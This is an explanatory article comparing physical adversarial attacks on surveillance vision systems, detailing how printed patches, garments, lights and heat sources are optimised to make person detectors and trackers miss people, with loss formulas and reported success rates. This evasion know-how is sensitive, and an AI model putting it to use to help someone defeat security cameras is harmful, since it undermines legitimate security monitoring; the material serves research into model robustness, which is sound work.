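# Physical adversarial attacks on security surveillance: person detection, re-identification, tracking and action recognition compared

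## The surveillance pipeline and what counts as a physical attack on it

Automated video surveillance uses software to find people in camera footage, match them across cameras, follow their movements and label their actions. Most of this software now uses deep neural networks, which learn tasks from large sets of examples. A physical adversarial attack tries to make such a network err by changing something in front of the camera. An attacker might wear a shirt with a computed pattern printed on it, hang a poster in the background or carry a lamp. The attacker needs no access to the computer running the network.

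*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) cites a projection of one billion surveillance cameras worldwide in 2021. It sorts the attacks by task into detection, identification, tracking and action recognition. Identification includes both face recognition, which needs a usable view of the face, and person re-identification, which matches images of one person by body and clothing. A camera high on a wall often captures only body and clothing.

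### One person, several cameras

Suppose a woman parks on the second floor of a car park, walks to a stairwell and leaves by the street door. One camera covers the parking bays, another the stairwell and a third the street door, and their views do not overlap.

The person detector works on one still image, or frame, at a time. It draws a box around each possible person and gives each box a confidence score. The woman might get 0.91 and a coat hanging in a car window 0.22. The system's operator sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the coat's box. It would also remove the woman's box if a pattern on her clothes lowered her score to 0.4, even though she would still be clearly visible on the recording.

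No camera films the woman between the bays and the stairwell, so the software uses re-identification to match her images from the two places. It crops the frame to her bounding box, and a neural network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises her appearance. The software compares this embedding with those of people filmed elsewhere and ranks their images by similarity. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the first image shows the same person. A ranking always has a first image, so unless the operator sets a minimum similarity, a failed search returns a stranger's image instead of nothing.

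Face recognition has a similar design. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera, a stage that aligns the face and a network that extracts features for comparison. But these features come from the face, so a scarf across the mouth and nose can stop a face recogniser while barely affecting a match based on the body.

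Tracking links the woman's boxes over time within one camera's view. A common design, tracking by detection, takes the detector's boxes in each new frame and matches them to existing tracks by predicted position and often by embedding. The output is a numbered path, which might show that person 14 entered on the left, stopped at a grey car and left on the right. When two people cross, the tracker can assign number 14 to the wrong person or give the woman a new number, an error called an identity switch. Other trackers need no detector after an operator or a program marks the target in one frame. They search each later frame for the region most similar to the marked image.

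Action recognition takes a clip of consecutive frames and outputs a label such as "walking" or "opening a door", usually with a score for every label on a fixed list. The order of the frames matters, because a single image of a hand on a car door does not show whether the door is opening or closing.

Re-identification needs person detection first, to supply the box used to cut out the person, and so does tracking by detection, but some other designs do not. A tracker that follows a marked image needs only a starting box, which a human can draw. Many action recognisers take the whole clip without boxes, though systems that label each person's action separately do need them. Nguyen and colleagues include such designs in their survey, so their description of detection as the first and crucial task, which has to come before any further processing, is too strong. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro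 (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, are more careful and call person detection "often the first stage".

These dependencies determine how far an error spreads. If the detector misses the woman in every frame, the tracker has no boxes to link and re-identification has no cut-out to search with, yet a whole-clip action recogniser could still report somebody opening a car door. If the detector misses her in a few frames, a tracker can bridge the gap. This is why Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that suppressing a detector in one frame may have limited practical effect. Errors can also begin at a later stage. A pattern might leave her box intact throughout and corrupt only the embedding or the track number attached to it.

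### From altered pixels to printed patterns

The idea of an adversarial attack comes from work on image files. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a barely perceptible change, computed to maximise the network's error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on a different part of the data. This effect is called transfer, and attacks on unknown models still rely on it.

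*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one and makes the model give the wrong output. If f is the model, x an image and y the right answer, an adversarial example is x + δ, where f(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ stays below some small limit. For example, an altered picture of a panda still looks like a panda to people, but the classifier labels it as another animal.

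In such experiments the attacker edits pixel values directly, which in practice requires access to the system somewhere between the camera and the model. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) calls this difficult in the real world but treats digital attacks as the basis for physical ones. The woman in the car park can affect the model only by changing what the camera captures. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, define a physical adversarial attack as one that makes its changes in physical space. They divide it into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor and attacking the model with the captured image.

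Wang and colleagues call this route "virtual-to-real-to-virtual", and information is lost at both steps. Printers and fabrics lose colour and fine detail. The camera then resamples what remains, under the conditions of the scene. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensor noise as the obstacles.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, gave an early measurement of how often adversarial images stop working once they are printed and photographed. They altered photographs so that a standard image classifier would mislabel them, printed the results on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and ran the classifier on the new photographs. Their destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after this treatment. They varied the largest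 change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and compared three ways of computing the change: one step that raises the model's error, many small steps that raise it, and many small steps towards the label that the model scored as least likely. The destruction rates for randomly chosen images were as follows.

| Largest change per pixel | One step | Many small steps | Many steps towards the least likely label |
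|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Coarse, strong changes survived printing and photographing best. With the one-step method and a limit of 16, the classifier correctly labelled only 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 79.8% of the photographed originals. Changes aimed at the least likely label did far more damage on the computer, cutting accuracy to 1% at the same limit, but they mostly lost their effect when printed. The overall pattern is clear, but each figure rests on at most 102 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

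Kurakin and colleagues also simulated disturbances one at a time. Shifts in brightness and contrast undid few of the adversarial changes, but blur, noise and JPEG compression, which all tend to be common in surveillance footage, undid as many as 80 to 90% of those made by multi-step methods. The printing test involved easier conditions than surveillance usually does, with a flat sheet, indoor light and a phone pointed roughly straight at the page. However, the researchers did not try to make their changes robust to being photographed, and they regarded their success rates as a lower bound for attacks designed with the camera in mind.

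In drive-by tests, a recogniser often misread altered road signs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) includes this among the counter-examples to an earlier claim that changing conditions in a moving car made adversarial examples no concern for object detection. An attack that survives printing and recapture does not need direct access to the data fed into a model, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out.

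Attackers usually get around the loss by no longer requiring the change to be faint. A physical pattern covers a limited area but may change the pixels there by a large amount. Wang and colleagues write the attacked image as (1 − M)·x + M·p, where p is the pattern and M is a map that equals 1 where the pattern lies and 0 elsewhere. This removes the small limit on δ, but the pattern must keep working as light, angle and distance vary, so attackers average over many simulated views when they compute it.

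The resulting patterns are usually large and visible, so stealth means making them look like ordinary clothing or decoration. Wei and colleagues describe a "trilemma" in which attackers trade effectiveness, stealth and robustness against one another. The choice of carrier, the object that bears the pattern, affects all three.

### Four ways in which attacks differ

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks partly by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the learned parameters. NIST considers the white-box assumptions very strong but justifies them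 as a way to test a system against the worst case.

Someone wearing an adversarial shirt in a car park has less access to the detector than many black-box attackers in the literature, because they cannot send it images and see its scores. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists repeated queries, transfer and surrogate models as the black-box routes. Without queries, the wearer or the shirt's maker has to compute the pattern on a surrogate model that they can inspect, and hope it transfers to the real detector. A black-box result that depended on thousands of queries is therefore weak evidence about whether the shirt would work.

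Attacks also differ in the error they aim to cause. An evasion attack makes the system miss a person or fail to recognise them, while an impersonation attack makes it return the identity of a particular other person. (NIST uses "evasion attack" more broadly, for altering the inputs to a model already in use.) Impersonation is normally harder because it requires one specific wrong answer. It also requires a system that identifies people. Detectors don't, so the nearest equivalent is making a detector label a person as a chosen object. Dela Cruz and colleagues point to two other outcomes that fit neither term well: ghost detections, which can flood a system with objects that do not exist, and identity switches, where everyone still has a bounding box but someone has the wrong identity number.

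Attacks also differ in where the carrier sits. Wei and colleagues distinguish changes to the target, to the camera and to the space between them, as with projected light. A shirt worn from the bays to the exit has to work on every camera along the way, even as the fabric folds and the wearer turns. A poster fixed to the stairwell wall may affect everyone who passes but has no effect at the exit. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes posters used against trackers and a flickering lamp used against action recognisers.

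Most carriers show their pattern the whole time they are in view, but some stay inactive until triggered. Dela Cruz and colleagues discuss patches that need a trigger and clothing whose thermal pattern appears only when the wearer activates it. While the pattern is off, a guard who inspects the garment, or an engineer who tests the camera on someone wearing it, may find nothing wrong.

None of these answers determines the others. A garment with an off state may be used for evasion or impersonation, and its maker may or may not know the target model. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack achieves its aim, is hard to interpret without knowing which combination of answers applies to the attack.

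### Disguise, occlusion, glare and computed patterns

Surveys differ on how many of the older ways of hiding from cameras, which predate computed patterns, to include. Nguyen and colleagues place the novelty masks that armed robbers wear under "human-designed adversarial attacks", next to make-up and light-emitting glasses. A narrower definition keeps different mechanisms apart by requiring that a physical adversarial attack leave enough of the person in the image for the task and cause the error through a pattern chosen for its effect on a model. One way to test this is to replace the pattern with a plain or random one of the same size, shape and brightness. If the system fails just as often, the pattern contributed nothing and the object only blocked the camera's view.

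By this check a balaclava is not an adversarial attack, because any opaque cloth would work as well. It hides the face from a human guard as much as from a face recogniser. Body-based tasks should suffer much less, since the person's build, coat and walk remain visible. A lifelike mask can let the wearer impersonate somebody else (Nguyen and colleagues describe one that copies the face of the artist Leo Selvaggio), but this does not depend on a weakness peculiar to the model either, because the recogniser identifies the face that is in the picture.

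Clothing supplies much of the re-identification embedding, so a woman who arrives in a red parka and leaves in a grey jacket may drop far down the ranking. This is disguise rather than an adversarial attack, because the camera works, she is fully visible and the embedding accurately describes her new appearance. A printed garment designed to defeat re-identification should still outperform an ordinary change of clothes before its effect is attributed to the pattern. For impersonation, the fair comparison is with someone who copies the other person's outfit.

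An umbrella hides a person's head and shoulders from a high camera. This is occlusion, since the model receives no image of the hidden parts, and a human watching the footage might also overlook the person. If the umbrella carried a pattern computed to fool the model, the effects of the occlusion and the pattern would mix, and only a trial with a plain umbrella in the same position could separate them.

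Infrared lamps can act even earlier, at the sensor. Many security cameras respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and a strong enough source saturates the pixels around it. No later model can recover what the glare hides. Because this disables the sensor, it is closer to what NIST calls an availability breakdown, in which an attacker disrupts other users' access to a service, than to an integrity violation, in which the system produces predictions that suit the attacker.

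However, the use of a lamp does not by itself show whether an attack exploits the model or only causes glare. Nguyen and colleagues describe glasses from Japan's National Institute of Informatics whose lights thwart face detection by adding noise around the eyes and nose. They also describe a cap from Fudan University that casts infrared light on the face at positions chosen by an algorithm, so that a face recogniser identified the wearer as the musician Moby. Glare can explain a missed face but is unlikely to explain a match with one particular celebrity, so the cap exploits the model.

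Hand-designed make-up can also exploit a model. *CV Dazzle* (Harvey, 2011) presents a form of camouflage that Harvey created in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University, meant to break machine vision while leaving the wearer perceptible to people. He aimed it at the Viola-Jones face detector, an older program that, he explains, depends heavily on the dark areas around the eyes, on symmetry and on the bridge of the nose. The make-up and hairstyles disturb those cues. The same amount of paint in arbitrary places would presumably do less, so CV Dazzle counts as adversarial. The difference between hand-designed and computed patterns is one of degree. A genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and recombines the better candidates, guided the first CV Dazzle looks, and Nguyen and colleagues classify as "human-designed" a face mask whose line pattern came from an automated search against another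 old detector.

These precursors became outdated. Harvey writes that a version for deep networks would require finding vulnerabilities in those algorithms, and he made two more looks for that purpose in 2020. His HyperFace textile took the opposite approach and presented the Viola-Jones detector with many false faces. Nguyen and colleagues write that a scarf of this kind disrupts software's ability to distinguish and recognise faces. But Harvey describes the pattern only as a decoy for one detection algorithm. He says he has not tested it on any other and that it is no longer useful as camouflage.

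A shirt printed with a pattern computed against a person detector fully meets the narrow definition. The wearer stands in the open, the camera works and a guard sees a person in a loud shirt, but the print pushes the detector's score for her below the threshold. The shirt's effect on re-identification, however, is partly disguise, because it covers whatever she would otherwise have worn. There is also no particular reason to expect the print to change the label that an action recogniser gives to her movements over a whole clip, since it was computed against a detector that processes one frame at a time.

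## How a pattern is made to work through a real camera

To make one pattern work under changing light, angle and distance, attackers simulate many views on a computer and search for the pattern that does best across them. Nguyen and colleagues fit the computed attacks in their survey, whatever the surveillance task, into one objective. In slightly changed notation, the attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises

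E[ L_task( t( A(p, x) ) ) ] + L_phys(p)

x is a photograph or clip from a training set, and A places the pattern on its carrier in that image. The function t then alters the result as a real scene and camera might. L_task, the task loss, is low when the target model makes the error the attacker wants. E is the average over many images and many simulated conditions. L_phys, the physical loss, penalizes patterns that would print badly or look like noise. It depends only on the pattern, so it is outside the average.

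The search usually starts from random pixels. Software places the pattern, simulates the camera, runs the model and computes the losses. It then works backwards through these steps to find how a small change in each pixel of the pattern would affect the total loss, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. Developers use the same procedure, backpropagation, to train neural networks, but here it changes the pattern while the network's weights stay fixed. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used it to compute a patch that could hide a person holding it from YOLOv2, an older detector that processes a whole frame in one pass.

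### Placing the pattern and simulating the camera

Thys and colleagues ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians to get a box around each person, so they did not need photographs labelled by hand. They then pasted the current patch at a fixed position inside each box, which limited where the patch worked. When it failed in their tests, it was usually off the centre of the body, where it had never been placed during the search.

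The next step is to simulate the camera. Thys and colleagues randomly rotated and rescaled the patch, added noise, and varied its brightness and contrast. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, applied the disturbances roughly in the order a real shirt would undergo them. They bent the pattern as cloth bends, shifted its colours as a printer does, blurred and rescaled the person, and then changed the brightness of the whole scene.

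The software has to be able to work backwards through every simulated step, which limits how faithful the simulation can be. It cannot work backwards through the chip that turns a camera's raw sensor readings into a picture, for example. Wei and colleagues describe an attack whose designers trained a small network to imitate the chip and worked backwards through that instead.

### What the losses measure

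For each candidate box, YOLOv2 gives an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a probability for each class, such as "person" or "dog". Thys and colleagues tried lowering the objectness score, the probability of "person", and the product of the two on edited images. With the patch that lowered objectness, the detector still found 26% of the people. It found 39% with the patch that lowered the product and 78% with the patch that lowered only the class probability, compared with 87% with a patch of random noise. Patches trained to lower the class probability, alone or in the product, also tended to make the detector label people as some other class. One such patch looked like a teddy bear to humans, and the detector classified it as one. The team expected patches of this kind to transfer poorly to models trained without that class.

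Other detectors need different task losses. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one, so Xu and colleagues pushed all of its candidate boxes towards the "background" class. The task loss would compare embeddings for re-identification and use the scores for a whole clip for action recognition. The rest of the objective can stay much the same.

The physical loss of Thys and colleagues has two parts. The first, a printability penalty, takes each pixel of the patch, finds the nearest colour in a set C that a printer can reproduce, and adds up the distances:

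L_print = Σ min |p_pixel − c|, with the minimum taken over the colours c in C

A pixel adds nothing to this penalty if the printer can match its colour exactly, but a neon green far outside the printer's range adds a lot. Without the penalty, the search could produce a pattern that depends on colours the printer would replace with duller ones.

The second part, total variation, compares each pixel with the neighbours below it and to its right:

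L_tv = Σ √( (p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)² )

On a grey scale from 0 to 1, total variation is zero for a uniform patch and reaches its maximum, √2 per pixel, for a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. Penalising total variation therefore steers the search towards broad areas of colour, which survive blur and distance better than fine speckle does. Coarse and strong changes also survived best in Kurakin and colleagues' printing tests.

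The attacker multiplies each penalty by a weight before adding it to the task loss, and Thys and colleagues chose the weights by trial. Xu and colleagues found it hard to choose a good weight for the printability penalty, and the penalty's abrupt changes made the search harder. They dropped the penalty, printed a chart of known colours on a shirt and fitted a formula that predicts how each colour comes out, which in effect moved printing from the physical loss into the simulated camera. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the search to a small palette of colours that survive conversion to printing inks.

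None of this makes a pattern inconspicuous, since smooth blobs in printable colours can look very odd on a shirt. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) notes that patches made with both penalties still catch the eye.

### Averaging over views

The averaging in the objective is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* because adversarial images that worked in one exact view often failed after a slight turn or a change of light. For example, suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5 and an attacker tests three patterns in the same three views.

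| Pattern | Score in view 1 | Score in view 2 | Score in view 3 | Mean score | Views below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 2 |

Pattern B is the better choice because it hides the wearer in all three views, whereas A works only in view 1. Comparing the means, 0.40 for B and 0.60 for A, leads the attacker to choose B. Comparing only view 1 would favor A, with 0.10 against 0.35 for B.

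Pattern C shows how averaging can mislead. It has the lowest mean of the three, yet the detector easily finds the wearer in view 3. Scores far below the threshold bring no extra benefit, but they lower the mean and can outweigh a complete failure in another view. When a person walks past a camera, one such failure may be enough to raise an alarm.

Zhou and colleagues changed the average to deal with this. Their loss covers a whole walking sequence and weights each frame in proportion to exp(γs), where s is the frame's score and γ sets how strongly the worst frames dominate. If the three views in the table were frames and γ were 2, the weighted means would be 0.78 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.73 for C, so B would clearly be the best. In tests on real walkers, printed clothes designed with this weighting succeeded in 86.2% of frames on average, compared with 71.3% for clothes designed without it.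 The difference was much larger for whole clips, with the detector failing in every frame of 39.6% of clips with the weighting and only 4.2% without it.

In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) rendered clothed figures from many angles. They sampled an angle more often when the detector could still find the person from it, which focused the search for a pattern on the hard views.

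No computer can average over every possible view, so Athalye and colleagues drew a new random sample of views at each step of the search. This was enough for a solid object. They computed a colouring for a 3D-printed turtle that was meant to make an image classifier label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. A baseball coloured to be labelled "espresso" was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled as intended and 10 labelled correctly.

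Athalye and colleagues report that making an adversarial object robust to a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to its appearance. They were trying to keep the change faint, and widening the range made it more visible. Designers of adversarial clothing mostly don't try to make the print faint, but a single print still has to work from more views, and a pattern that works from one angle may be useless from another.

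The simulated range also limits where the pattern can be expected to work. Zhou and colleagues recomputed Hu and colleagues' pattern with its original code and tested it in simulation with cameras looking down at 40° to 70°. It succeeded in 21% to 58% of frames, depending on the angle. Hu and colleagues had reported 94.5% against the same detector in their own simulation, under other test conditions. Zhou and colleagues' own pattern reached 87% or more at every angle, but they had computed it for that range of camera heights. Their comparison therefore reflects the views each team simulated as much as the quality of each method.

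### Folding cloth, moving bodies and natural-looking images

Rotating and resizing a flat patch models a handheld board fairly well, but not a shirt, which wrinkles. Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed people walking in it and used the corners of the squares to measure how the cloth bent in each frame. They reproduced the bends with a thin plate spline, a formula that smoothly warps a flat image so that chosen points land in given positions, and applied these warps to the pattern during the search.

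Adding the warps raised success against YOLOv2 from 48% to 74% of frames in simulation, and from 37% to 57% with real shirts. The technique takes fairly little work, since it needs only some footage of a person in a test shirt. But it models only the cloth that the camera sees from the front. Success dropped sharply once the wearer turned about 30°, because part of the pattern was out of sight.

Designing a pattern that also covers the wearer's sides and back requires a three-dimensional model. The software drapes a virtual garment over a virtual body, colours it from a flat layout of the cloth pieces, and renders it from any direction. Athalye and colleagues had already treated rendering as one more transformation to average over. For a given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the flat layout plus a constant, so it is easy to work backwards from a desired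 change in the picture to a change in the layout. New poses took so much computation that the team reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

Two edges that meet at a garment's seam may lie far apart on the flat layout, so warping the layout directly can move colour from the back of a shirt to its front. Hu and colleagues therefore made a second layout in which neighbouring points on the garment stay neighbours, warped that, and carried the result back to the printable layout. They also shifted the points of the 3D model to allow for bodies and clothes that differ from it. Against Faster R-CNN, real clothes with patterns computed using these distortions succeeded in 85.9% of trials, compared with 19.3% for patterns computed without them. A random camouflage print scored 0%, so camouflage clothing alone does not explain the result. The trial was small, with three actors of almost the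 same height.

Zhou and colleagues went further and simulated the physics of the fabric, from soft and light to stiff and heavy, on a walking figure. Without this simulation, the attack with real clothes succeeded in 56.6% of frames, down from 86.2%. All three teams found that realistic deformation makes a large difference, but each tested its own method, with no outside group involved.

A pattern made to work through a real camera does not necessarily look natural to people, and the two goals can conflict. Hu and colleagues limited their search to patterns that resemble digital camouflage, built from a few colours in irregular patches. Letting the search depart further from a random camouflage print increased the success rate but made the result look less like camouflage. Ninety-three people rated pictures of T-shirts for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7, and one of these patterns scored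 4.89. Two ordinary textures scored 5.05 and 6.08, while five earlier adversarial designs scored significantly lower than the camouflage. The raters were looking at pictures on a screen, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the clothing would draw a guard's attention.

Image generators offer another way to make a pattern look natural. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into an image. After training on real photographs, it produces images that resemble them. The attacker writes the pattern as p = G(z) and searches for a z that gives an effective pattern, instead of changing pixels one by one. The result might look like a dog's face rather than coloured noise.

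Nguyen and colleagues explain that the designers of one such patch capped the length of z and could trade realism against attack strength by adjusting the cap. A generator can produce only the kinds of images it has learned to make, which may not include the most effective pattern. Hu and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation. When they tiled earlier patches over whole garments, those from a GAN succeeded in 43.7% of cases and those from Thys and colleagues' unconstrained method in 72.3%. Neither patch was designed for tiling, so the gap is only a rough guide.

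Later methods tried to reduce this drawback. *DAP* (2023) returns to changing pixels directly, with an objective meant to keep the patch natural-looking. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. It reports patches that looked more natural than those of similar methods and remained competitive as attacks, which suggests that the gain was mainly in appearance.

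### When the attacker cannot inspect the model

All the searches described so far work backwards through the detector, which requires its weights. The operator of a surveillance system has no reason to publish them. An attacker without the weights can use a surrogate model or learn from the target's outputs.

The surrogate can be a ready-made detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant in which the attacker sends images to the target, records its outputs and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. The paper calls only this variant "black-box" and uses "grey-box" for plain transfer, which differs from NIST's usage.

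Patterns transfer unevenly between detectors. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a pattern computed on YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN succeeded in 61 to 74% of frames against that detector, but in only 10 to 13% against the other. Hu and colleagues' camouflage, computed on Faster R-CNN, reached 92% against Mask R-CNN, a close relative, but 23% against YOLOv3. Zhou and colleagues' clothes, computed on YOLOv3, transferred better. When worn, they succeeded in 84% of frames against the much newer YOLOv8 and in 63% against Deformable DETR, which has a different design. Zhou and colleagues credit their varied simulation, which is plausible, but the higher rate was again against a detector in the same family as the one used to compute the pattern.

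An attacker can also compute one pattern against several surrogates at once. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of combining a pair of detectors. Minimising the average loss gave 60% success against YOLOv2 but only 32% against Faster R-CNN. Giving more weight to the detector that the pattern was fooling less gave 53% and 47%. Patterns made for a single detector did much better, at 74% and 61%, so covering both detectors made the pattern less effective against each. A pattern that fools two known detectors may still fail against a third.

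Query attacks need no surrogate model. The attacker submits an image, reads the scores, changes the pattern and tries again, using the scores to estimate the gradient that backpropagation would compute with access to the model. The difficulty is the number of queries. A colour patch of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 values, so testing a small change to each would take 270,000 queries for a single step of the search.

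An image generator shrinks the search because its latent vector is far shorter than the patch's list of pixel values. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) searches these vectors with an evolution strategy. The program draws random latent vectors around the current one, generates a patch from each, queries the detector and moves towards the vectors that gave better results. Its objective adds total variation and a realism term to the detection loss. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023), which summarises the same work, gives the relatively small search space as the reason for using a generator. The generator also makes the patch look natural.

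People walking past a camera cannot see how the software responds to queries, so the method suits a security tester or an attacker who can run a copy of the same software elsewhere. After the last query, the pattern must still work when printed and filmed.

### What different carriers allow

The objective is the same whether the pattern is on cloth, on a wall or in a beam of light, but the carrier determines what the attacker can vary and what the simulation must include. The table compares the main types in general terms, though individual designs can differ.

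| Carrier | Who must control what | Angles from which it works | Can it vary over time? | Sensors that register it | Would a bystander notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a board or shirt front | The wearer, who must keep it facing the camera | Roughly frontal | No, apart from folds in the cloth | Colour cameras | Usually, because most patches are bright and odd |
| Full garment | The wearer, whose whole outfit carries the pattern | Many, if the maker simulated them | No, apart from folds | Colour cameras | Often, but less so if it resembles ordinary clothing |
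| Poster or screen | Someone with access to a place in the camera's view | Those from which the camera sees it clearly | A poster cannot, a screen can | Colour cameras | They would see it but might take it for decoration |
| Projected or flickering light | Someone who can light the person, the scene or the lens | Depends on where the light falls and how bright the surroundings are | Yes | Visible or near-infrared cameras, depending on the light | Usually if visible, but not if it is infrared or flickers very fast |
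| Heat source | The wearer, who must carry it and keep it powered | Those from which the warm areas are in view | Yes, if the wearer can switch it | Thermal cameras | The heat is invisible, but the equipment may show |

Wei and colleagues rate each type of carrier for effectiveness, stealth and robustness. Clothing gets the highest rating, or ties for it, on all three. Light matches clothing for effectiveness and stealth but shares the lowest rating for robustness, and small bulbs used against thermal cameras rank last for stealth. These ratings are the surveyors' judgements, not measurements, and clothing's stealth rating looks generous. They reason that a pattern is easier to hide when somebody can wear it. But although a shirt is an ordinary object, Hu and colleagues observe that most adversarial patches make clothes look strange, and the low naturalness scores of earlier designs support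 them.

A carrier that can change over time matters most against models that process many frames, such as trackers and action recognisers. A printed shirt shows the same pattern in every frame, altered only by the wearer's movement. A screen can show a sequence of patterns, although in one test that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a person held up a laptop showing a still pattern to attack a detector. Researchers have attacked action recognition with a lamp that flickers in a rhythm computed for a whole clip.

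An attacker can also use light to exploit the way a camera records. Many consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the rows of the picture one after another. If a lamp changes brightness during the reading, some rows come out lighter than others and the picture shows stripes. When the changes are too fast for the eye, people in the room see steady light. Wei and colleagues describe an attack on image classifiers that worked this way. Its designers had to include the shutter's timing in their simulation because the stripes depend on the camera's settings. Bright surroundings weaken any attack that uses light. A projected pattern fades, so a beam that works in a dim corridor may do nothing in a sunlit car park.

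Heat sources require a different simulation because a thermal camera records temperature rather than printed colour. A small bulb appears as a round spot, brightest in the middle and fading evenly outwards, and attackers have built patterns by choosing where to put these spots. With so few shapes available, they have far fewer possible patterns to search than with pixels, and they don't need to simulate the printer's colours. Bulbs work steadily for as long as they have power, but anyone standing nearby can see them.

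## Missed detection by visible-light cameras

A detector misses a person when the person is in view but none of its boxes counts as a correct detection. Every box on the person may score below the confidence threshold, or a box may pass the threshold but overlap the person too little. Testers measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the woman in the car park fills a box 60 pixels wide and 180 high, and the detector draws a box only around her legs, 60 pixels wide and 80 high, the IoU is 4,800 ÷ 10,800, or 0.44. A test that requires an IoU of 0.5 records a miss, but an alarm triggered by any "person" box would still go off.

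Success rates are hard to compare across studies because testers choose different confidence thresholds for counting a detection. Thys and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4, *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) at 0.5, and Xu and colleagues at 0.7. A wearer who scores 0.6 counts as hidden in Xu and colleagues' tests but as detected in the other two. Xu and colleagues chose the high threshold because both of their detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal clothes. They also counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found a companion in ordinary clothes, which excludes frames in which it would have missed everybody.

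### What a pattern has to suppress

A one-stage detector such as YOLOv2 processes the image once and scores a fixed set of candidate boxes. It divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and scores five boxes of different shapes in each cell. An image of 416 by 416 pixels therefore produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates, each with an objectness score and a set of class probabilities. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN begins with a region proposal network, which gives each candidate only an objectness score. A second network then classifies the best candidates as a person, some other object or background.

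Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, explain why detectors are harder to fool than image classifiers. A detector may produce hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap one person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and removes the others that overlap it, so that each person ends up with one box. If a pattern lowers only that box's score, the clean-up step keeps the next best one and the detector still finds the person. The pattern has to push the scores of all the overlapping boxes below the detection threshold at once.

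Thys and colleagues and Xu and colleagues trained their patterns to lower the highest score in each image. Wu and colleagues instead added up a penalty over all candidates:

L_obj = E[ Σ max(S_i + 1, 0)² ]

S_i is the score of candidate i, and a positive score means the detector detects something there. A candidate that scores 2 adds 9 to the sum, one that scores 0 adds 1, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. The search therefore gains nothing by lowering scores that are already well below the threshold. A plain average can go wrong because lowering those scores also reduces it.

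For one-stage detectors, Wu and colleagues used the "person" score as S_i. For two-stage detectors, they used the objectness score from the region proposal network, so that no box on the person would reach the classifier. Xu and colleagues' attack on Faster R-CNN targeted the classifier instead.

### A board, then a shirt

Earlier physical attacks on detectors targeted objects with a fixed appearance, such as stop signs. People vary far more in clothing, build and pose. To handle this variation, Thys and colleagues trained a pattern on photographs of many different pedestrians. They printed it on a board about 40 by 40 cm, which a person holds in front of the body. Their footage shows YOLOv2 failing to detect someone who holds the board, but they gave no success rate for the printed board. They reported that their patterns transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

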